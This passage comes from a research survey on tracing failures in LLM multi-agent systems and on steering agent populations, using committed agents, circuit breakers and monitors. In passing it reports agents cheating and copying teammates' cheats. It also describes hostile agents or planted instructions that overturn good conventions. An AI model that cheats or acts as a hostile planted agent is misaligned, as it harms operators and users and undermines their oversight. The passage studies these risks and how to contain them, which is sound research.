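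*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) presents one of the most accurate methods. The method starts from the wrong final answer and traces back through the messages that contributed to it. It then works forwards to find where an error entered, which agents passed it on and whether any agent corrected it. It also looks for loops in which agents repeat themselves without progress. This leaves up to four suspect steps, and a language model judges which of them, if corrected, would have made the run succeed. Guo and colleagues' method checks whether agents faithfully used the information they received, to separate those that introduced an error from those that repeated it.

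The table gives the share of failures in which each method agreed with the experts when it was not given the correct answer to the task. The first two rows are Liao and colleagues' figures for simpler methods.

| Method | Agent, hand-built team | Step, hand-built team | Agent, assembled teams | Step, assembled teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 12% | 4% | 29% | 19% |
| One model reads the whole log | 48% | 5% | 60% | 16% |
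| Liao and colleagues | 74% | 33% | 67% | 50% |
| Guo and colleagues | 59% | 31% | 67% | 54% |

These methods are much better than guessing, but their answers would still need checking. On the hand-built team, Liao and colleagues found the right step in 19 of 58 failures, Guo and colleagues in 18, and *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) in 17. These small differences mean little, because a result of 19 out of 58 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 22% to 46%.

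Newer models did not solve the problem by themselves. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) gave the logs directly to five recent models from Chinese companies, including DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8-Max. On the hand-built team, the best results were 60% for identifying the responsible agent and 12% for identifying the step. The comparison did not include the strongest American models, which may do better. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) tested a rule that used no language model and looked for error messages, repeated text and drift away from the task. It found the right step 17% of the time, the same as a GPT-4o judge.

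### Disagreement about the right answer

Some of the low scores reflect disagreement about what counts as the cause. Suppose one agent invents a fact and a second agent, whose job is to check facts, lets it through. Who&When defines the decisive step as the earliest one whose correction would have made the run succeed, which here is the invention. Chen and colleagues' benchmark counts the failed check as the cause, because the team could still have recovered until then. Both answers are reasonable, but a method that gives either one would be scored right on one benchmark and wrong on the other.

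In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts marked every step that they thought contributed to each of 289 failures. Of the steps marked by at least one expert, 16% were marked by all three and 56% by only one. Some disagreements arose because the experts had different ideas of how the agents should have approached the task, for instance by searching the web or by writing a program.

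According to In and colleagues, earlier benchmarks made language models look worse at attribution than they are. This is probably part of the explanation, but experts agree much more in some settings. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three annotators picked the earliest mistake responsible for each failure. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.91 on one set of tasks, with runs of about 29 steps, and 0.67 on software projects, with runs of about 120 steps. Choosing one step by an agreed rule leaves less room for disagreement than marking every step that seems to have contributed. Longer runs probably also contain more steps that could plausibly have caused the failure.

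### Errors that researchers plant

Planting an error avoids the need for expert opinion. *Who&When Pro* replays the beginning of a successful run exactly, inserts an error at a chosen step and lets the agents continue. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark keeps only the runs that then fail. This produced 12,326 failures, each with a cause established by intervention. The procedure leaves out cases like the cancelled order, where a second error would have caused the failure anyway.

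Methods for tracing a failure to the step that caused it score far better on planted errors than on natural ones. Guo and colleagues found the right step in 81% of Magentic-One's planted failures, compared with 31% of its natural ones. Run length explains some of the gap, since their accuracy on planted errors fell to 56% in runs with more than seven agent steps.

Planted errors can also be recognised without tracing. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, trained a simple program to score each step's text without using the rest of the run. In two of the agent systems in *Who&When Pro*, it found 95% and 100% of the planted errors. In one of these systems, the agent's written reasoning stopped after the planted error in 310 of 311 runs, so choosing the last step with reasoning almost always identified the error.

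Language models trained on that system's labels reached nearly 100% accuracy. When Xu and Gao filled in the missing reasoning after the error, the trained models' accuracy fell by 31 to 99 percentage points, while models without this training lost at most 9. The trained models had apparently learned to spot where the reasoning stopped more than to find the mistake.

On another benchmark, a program that looked only at the words of the current step found 66% of planted errors but 20% of natural ones. GPT-4.1 found 48% of planted errors and 55% of natural ones. A company that chose between them by their scores on planted errors would pick the one that is worse at finding errors that occur in practice. Guo and colleagues removed hidden fields that gave away the planted step in 636 of 811 Magentic-One runs, but the wording of the errors may still have helped their method.

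### Shifting meanings and repeatable runs

Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single-Agent Safety*, give a more basic reason why tracing might fail. As agents paraphrase one another, their words may gradually take on meanings specific to the network. Tracing then becomes harder "not because data are missing but because interpretation itself becomes unstable". An investigator could have every message and still misread them, just as a reader of old letters may not realise that a word has changed its meaning.

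Their paper is conceptual and reports no experiments. Words and ideas do change in agent populations. On the German wikis, for example, agents used their own label, "R4". But in the systems that Chen and colleagues studied, missing data was a large part of the problem, since restoring it greatly improved accuracy on the step. Those systems worked on one task at a time, so the result is weak evidence about networks that run for months and can develop their own vocabulary.

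Replay partly avoids the problem of meaning. Researchers can delete a message, or swap it for one from another run, and measure the effect without understanding the message. But they do need to understand it to write a sensible correction, or to say what kind of message would have the same effect next time. Shifting meanings therefore interfere more with explaining how an outcome came about than with finding the message that triggered it.

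An operator replaying a run can reset its own agents, but not customers, websites that have since changed or another company's agents. In a market of agents, an investigator may be able to restore only a small part of the system. If the operator had recorded everything its agents received, it could play those inputs back, but only until a changed message led an agent to request something it had not requested in the original run.

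Rerunning agents has so far improved measured accuracy only slightly. When Chen and colleagues let their method restart runs and test suspected causes, its accuracy rose from 30.3% to 33.3% in identifying the responsible step and from 65.9% to 66.7% in identifying the responsible agent. The method still chose which causes to test by reading the log, so it could not test any it had missed there. The score also measured agreement with experts, so the method got no credit for a step the experts had not chosen, even if correcting that step rescued the run.

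Other researchers have used interventions to produce the labels themselves. *AgenTracer* replays failed runs with corrections and plants errors to train a small model to attribute failures. *Verifying the Verifiers* lets its automated judge run code and tests while investigating failures on a software benchmark. The best version's agreement with people scored 0.83, compared with 0.93 between people, though running code did not help every model.

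### Attributions checked by intervention

To settle how well attribution works, researchers need natural failures in systems they can reset. Each method would identify a step and propose a correction. The researchers would then restart the run from that step many times, half with the correction and half with the original message. A method would score well if its corrections prevented failures, regardless of the experts' judgments.

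Researchers would also need a control, because almost any step can look decisive if the correction contains the answer to the whole task. Each correction should use only what the agent could have known at the time, and the researchers should try equally helpful corrections at randomly chosen steps. If correcting the steps identified as decisive rescued no more runs than correcting random ones, the method would not be finding causes. Where no single correction worked, correcting two steps at once would show whether two errors had each been enough to cause the failure.

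A further test would separate the trigger of a particular failure from the conditions that let such failures happen. Researchers could turn each diagnosis into a lasting change, such as a new instruction or an extra check, and run the population on tasks it had not seen. The diagnosed cause would be a trigger if the change fixed only the original run, and a condition if it also made similar failures rarer on the new tasks.

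## Can a population of agents be steered or kept stable?

Operators can often keep a population of agents within limits even if they can't predict its path, as long as they notice a departure and correct it faster than it grows. Such interventions have worked in simulations of simple agents, in an experiment with language models and, once, in a crashing stock market. Most had side effects, and nobody has shown that any works across many kinds of agent network.

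When small causes have large effects, an operator's ability to steer a population of agents depends largely on being able to keep observing and correcting it. If the operator can do this, a small correction in the right place might be enough, because the population is so sensitive. Otherwise control might be hopeless, since every correction is also a disturbance with consequences that nobody can foresee.

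### Limits without forecasts

Suppose an operator wants half of a population of agents on each of two servers, and any departure from an even split doubles every round. Each round, the operator measures the split to within 0.1 percentage points and moves enough agents to cancel the measured departure. This leaves an error of at most 0.1 points, which doubles to 0.2 before the next correction. The split therefore stays within 0.2 points of even, and the operator never moves more than 0.3% of the agents in a round.

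Without corrections, the same 0.1 points would put everybody on one server after about nine rounds, so no one could forecast the split much further ahead. The operator can manage without such a forecast if it measures the split frequently and knows the immediate effect of its push. If it checked only every ten rounds, it would lose control. Physicists have steered chaotic lasers and electrical circuits with small, repeated adjustments since the early 1990s.

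Smith and Johnson, in *Predictability, Risk and Online Management in a Complex System of Adaptive Agents*, tried to steer a simulated population with a single adjustment made in advance. In their simulation, 101 agents repeatedly chose between two actions. Each agent had two rules for choosing, followed whichever had done better recently, and sat out if neither had done well enough. Smith and Johnson kept a running total of the choices and calculated the probability of each value it could reach. This gave them a corridor of likely paths, which sometimes narrowed as they looked further ahead. When the corridor was heading for a limit they had set, they made a fairly minor change to the mix of rules in the population, and the corridor turned away from the limit.

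They write that this control requires only minimal knowledge of the population, but their calculation used a complete table of which agents held which rules. The calculation is good evidence that a modest change can be enough. It is weaker evidence that an operator could find the right change for language-model agents, because nobody can list their rules.

### Changing how agents interact

In Huberman and Hogg's model of programs that choose between computers, old reports cause less trouble if the agents reconsider less often. Agents that reconsidered a fifth as often could tolerate reports five times as old. An engineer can therefore either provide fresher reports or have the agents reconsider less often, though the second option makes them slower to respond when a computer fails.

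Similar changes have had some success with language models. Committees diverged more slowly when agents could see fewer old arguments, and early warnings reduced cheating much more than labels marking a cheat as rejected. Another option is to change a channel that the agents share. On the German wikis, reordering the list of recent edits would probably have changed where hundreds of agents wrote, without anyone altering the agents.

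Hogg and Huberman (1991), in *Controlling Chaos in Distributed Systems*, proposed a method that doesn't require an operator to choose the right settings. It rewards whichever strategies are working, and the population finds a stable arrangement by itself. *Clustered Volatility in Multiagent Dynamics* sets out the steps:

1. Each agent has a strategy for using information, such as acting on the latest report or on one from some time ago.
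2. Every so often, the agent uses its strategy to choose a resource.
3. At other times, it reconsiders the strategy itself. It picks each strategy with a probability equal to the share of the population's total payoff that the strategy's users are earning.

The share of agents using a strategy then changes at the rate

γ × (strategy's share of the total payoff − strategy's share of the agents)

where γ is how often agents reconsider their strategies. If 20% of agents use a strategy and earn 25% of the payoff, more agents will adopt it.

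Oscillation dies down when strategies that earn more gain users. Agents that act on equally old reports all move together and arrive at a resource that has already filled up. An agent using reports of a different age moves at a different time, finds more room and earns more, so its strategy gains users until the agents' moves no longer coincide. In one calculation, agents could choose from 100 strategies, using reports between 5 and 45 time units old, and 99% of the agents started with the freshest reports. Their use of the resources was chaotic at first, then settled.

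The model also gives the mix of strategies needed for stability. It depends on *s*, which again measures how strongly agents respond to reported use. If some agents have completely up-to-date reports, the balance is stable however old the others' reports are, provided that the up-to-date share is greater than

(*s* − 1) / (2*s*)

This is 25% when *s* is 2 and 40% when *s* is 5. It always stays below half, so a well-informed minority can steady a population in which most agents act on outdated information.

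The method works only if at least one mix of the available strategies is stable, which is why Hogg and Huberman worked out the minimum diversity a system needs. Agents must be able to tell how well each strategy performs, from their own records or by watching others. Some agents must also keep using strategies that are doing badly, in case the population needs them later, since agents cannot be rewarded for a strategy that none of them uses. The simulations therefore kept at least five agents on each strategy.

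Even when these conditions held, the system did not stay stable. Once oscillation stops, strategies that use reports of different ages all receive the same reward, so rewards no longer keep the mix of strategies from changing. The mix then drifts at random until it becomes unstable and a burst of oscillation begins. During the burst, some strategies again receive higher rewards than others, which restores stability. These bursts occurred even with 5,000 agents. When agents switched strategies more often, the bursts were shorter but more frequent.

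The warning of a burst would be a drift in the mix of strategies, which an operator would miss by watching only how busy the computers were. The operator could prevent this drift by permanently fixing a stable mix, but the population might then be unable to cope if the payoffs changed.

Language-model agents don't choose strategies by this formula, but an operator could directly vary the information they receive. If half of the agents in Ezaki and colleagues' traffic experiment had received their information a day late, the two halves would at first have chosen opposite roads instead of all switching together. This kind of diversity helps because the agents react at different times. Other kinds can make a population less stable. Mixing models from several companies, for example, made committees diverge faster.

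### Acting through a few committed agents

An operator can also add a few agents that behave in a fixed way and let the rest adapt to them. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) measured how many such agents it takes to overturn an established convention.

Ashery and colleagues used a naming game in which agents scored points for choosing the same letter. With 24 agents and ten possible letters, populations of three of the four models agreed on one letter within about 15 rounds. When the only options were Q and M, populations of all four models ended on M more often than on Q, so the researchers called M the strong convention and Q the weak one.

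They then started populations in which every agent remembered only meetings where both players had used the same letter. They made some agents committed, meaning that these agents always played the other letter. The table gives the smallest number of committed agents that converted all the others.

| Model | Agents in the population | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
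|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

Llama 3.1 agents abandoned Q without any committed agents, while overturning M in a Llama 2 population required two-thirds of the agents to be committed, far more than a few agents. Ashery and colleagues cite an experiment with people in which the threshold was about 25%, but the thresholds in the table vary too much for that figure to be a reliable guide to any particular model.

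Committed agents achieve much less just below the threshold, because an ordinary agent has to meet several of them in a short time before it changes. Suppose that an agent changes letter once three of its last five partners have used the other letter. With two committed agents among 24, an ordinary agent has a 0.6% chance of meeting them at least three times in five interactions. With five, the chance is 7%, about 12 times as high. Each agent that changes also influences others.

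These thresholds are specific to the experiment. Agents met at random, so the committed ones could reach everybody, and for most models they had only 30 rounds to succeed. Llama 3 agents remembered three meetings and the others five. Ashery and colleagues ran each test ten times, or three times for Llama 3. All four models are now old. The wording of the prompt probably matters too, since a single change of wording made the outcome certain when Downes and colleagues rebuilt the game with a newer model.

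The same threshold applies to attackers, so if five honest agents can restore a good convention among 24 Claude agents, five hostile agents can destroy it. Ashery and colleagues warn that attackers could plant instructions to establish the norms they want. A population is especially vulnerable if its good behaviour is the weak convention, because one hostile agent among 48 may then be enough to overturn it.

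The operator does have some advantages. It can measure both thresholds before deploying the agents, and it may be able to change the prompt until the behaviour it wants becomes the strong convention. It can also limit how many agents one outsider may bring in. This limit would matter most in an open network, where copying an agent takes almost no effort and an outsider may not find it hard to supply a fifth of the population.

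### Stopping everyone at once

Stock exchanges have long experience of halting large populations of traders, many of which are now programs. They use circuit breakers, rules that suspend trading when prices move too far. The best-studied test of a very short halt came during the flash crash of 6 May 2010.

The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staff of two US regulators, the CFTC and the SEC. Prices were already falling on news of the European debt crisis when, at 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-Minis, futures contracts that track the S&P 500 share index. They were worth about $4.1 billion. The company's program was set to sell at 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price. An earlier sale of that size had taken more than five hours, but this one took 20 minutes.

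High-speed trading firms bought many of the contracts and soon began passing them back and forth. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended up with only about 200 more than before. The selling program responded to the higher volume by selling faster. Prices fell more than 5% in four and a half minutes, and orders to buy shrank to less than 1% of their morning level.

At 2:45:28, the exchange's software paused trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices steadied and then began to rise. The program that had set off the fall kept selling for about five more minutes as they rose, so the pause seems to have interrupted the feedback without removing the trigger. But there was no comparable market without a pause, so we can't tell whether prices would have recovered anyway. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, a joint advisory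 committee later concluded that the pause had worked well but that five seconds might be too short after major news.

Other halts made that afternoon worse. Many trading firms had set their programs to stop after sharp price moves. After these stopped, some firms offered to trade less and many withdrew completely, leaving almost nobody to trade with for some shares. More than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier, some as low as a penny and others as high as $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled them. Stopping everyone briefly gave buyers time to return, but each firm that stopped on its own left fewer traders for the rest. A network of agents could have the same problem if each company's agents shut down separately and other agents depended on them.

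The market-wide circuit breaker did not trip that day because the Dow Jones index fell 9.16% below the previous day's close, not quite enough to trigger it, as the SEC's chairman testified. But a lower trigger has its own risk, since traders who expect a halt may rush to sell before it comes and so cause it. Economists call this the magnet effect.

Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, compared a model market with and without a circuit breaker. With the breaker, prices became much more volatile and trading surged as prices approached the level that triggers a halt, which made a halt more likely. Data from real markets supported these predictions. An earlier version, quoted by Marginal Revolution (2023), found that a breaker could leave investors better or worse off overall, depending on whether they traded mainly to share risk or to speculate irrationally.

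Circuit breakers did worse in China. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* found that the halts of 4 and 7 January 2016 failed to stabilise the market, delayed the adjustment of prices to new information and contributed to volatility. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* proposes a remedy, which is to trigger halts based on how violently prices are moving rather than how far they have fallen. This weakened the magnet effect in the paper's model.

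The magnet effect should matter for agents that compete for something scarce and know that a halt is coming, such as purchasing agents bidding for the last stock. It should matter much less for copying, because an agent gains nothing by copying a teammate's cheat just before a pause.

A pause may do nothing to stop copying, because agents that restart with the same messages in their contexts will probably carry on as before. In a market, by contrast, new buyers can arrive during the pause. An operator would have to use the pause to remove accepted cheats from the record, add warnings or start new sessions. The operator would also have to act quickly, because in Vaid's networks the share of agents cheating on one problem grew by a factor of about 1.4 each round. At that rate, the share would be 2.7 times as large after a three-round delay.

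### Rules for whole populations

Lawmakers and regulators face the same problems with less information. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from Complex Systems Science for AI Governance*, draw on public health and climate policy, where governments also have to act before they know how serious a problem will become. They recommend intervening early and in ways that can be scaled up, designing adaptable institutions, and setting risk thresholds that trigger a response early enough to work.

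The case for acting early is strong when a behaviour is spreading, because each round of delay multiplies the number of agents to correct. It is weaker when most small disturbances die out by themselves. In one set of Watts's simulations, 999 of 1,000 shocks died out, so a regulator that reacted to every shock would have intervened unnecessarily 999 times.

Setting an alarm threshold therefore requires knowing how common serious failures are. Suppose one population in 100 is heading for serious harm, and a monitor raises an alarm for 90% of those and 5% of the rest. Among 10,000 populations, it would raise 90 correct alarms and 495 false ones, so only about 15% of alarms would be correct. A small response, such as a closer inspection, would still be worthwhile, but shutting the population down might not be. This supports Kolt and colleagues' preference for responses that can start small,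 but nobody yet has reliable figures for how often agent populations fail.

Adaptive institutions would need new measurements whenever the agents changed. For example, the share of committed agents needed to overturn M was 13% with Llama 3 and 42% with Llama 3.1, although differences in memory and population size may explain some of the increase. A rule based on the Llama 3 figure could have been badly wrong for Llama 3.1.

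*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025), a study from the Fraunhofer institute FOKUS in Berlin, tries to identify what regulators should look for. It reviews earlier examples and presents two scenarios. In the first, agents trade electricity on a smart grid, where they might follow one another into volatile trading, keep prices high without any explicit agreement, or produce chaos because they are so different from one another. In the second, agents that handle social welfare end up scoring citizens, although nobody set up a scoring system.

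The study is exploratory and classifies risks without showing how likely they are, which a regulator would need to know to set a threshold. The risks include herding among agents that are too alike and chaos among agents that are too different, so a simple rule requiring diversity might replace the first risk with the second.

*Agentic Hives* makes a more precise proposal, but it rests on more demanding assumptions. A central coordinator would charge each group of agents for the harm it does to others, much as governments tax pollution. The main result assumes that the coordinator knows exactly what every group produces and how the groups affect one another. If it doesn't, it has to ask the agents, which may gain by misreporting. The paper suggests mechanisms that reward honest reports, as second-price auctions do. But automatic bidders don't always learn to bid honestly in those auctions,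 so these mechanisms may fail with the software agents they are meant for.

### What stability can cost

A population can be stable and still behave badly. The strong convention in Llama 3.1 populations was hard for an attacker to overturn, but it would have been equally hard for an operator to correct if it had been harmful. Similarly, a trading halt that stops a panic also stops prices from reflecting real news.

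Operators could nearly eliminate cascades by preventing agents from reading one another's work, but they would also lose the benefits of interaction, such as the warnings that stopped cheating in Vaid's teams. A compromise that gave every agent the same instructions and memory would remove the differences in timing that steadied Hogg and Huberman's agents, and it might leave the population with only one way of solving its problems.

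How much diversity a population can lose without harm depends on the task. Agents that book meeting rooms need to do little more than agree. In a research group, a minority that refuses to follow the majority may be the only agents that are right, and an intervention that made them conform would count as a success on any measure of stability. Anyone who tests an intervention therefore has to measure the quality and variety of the agents' work as well as how stable the population is.

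### Comparing interventions on different networks

No experiment has yet compared these methods on the same agents. Researchers could run a population of agents with lasting memories on four kinds of network: fully connected, randomly linked, linked through a few hubs, and divided into close-knit groups. On each network, they could delay or vary the information agents receive, add committed agents, pause the whole population while they correct its records, or do nothing. Running each of the 16 combinations 100 times would take 1,600 runs.

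The researchers should write down in advance how large an effect they expect from each method, based on measurements of single agents or small groups. They should also repeat the runs with a few hostile agents that know which method the operator is using, since an attacker could try to trigger pauses or add its own committed agents. They should warn the agents before only half of the pauses, which would show whether language-model agents rush to act before a pause as traders do before a trading halt.

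Testing several networks matters because the operator of an open network seldom knows its shape. A handful of committed agents might succeed when agents meet at random, as they did in Ashery's experiment, but fail in a network of close-knit groups, where most agents never meet them. A method that works moderately well on all four networks would be more useful to an operator who doesn't know which kind it has than one that works perfectly on one and makes another worse.
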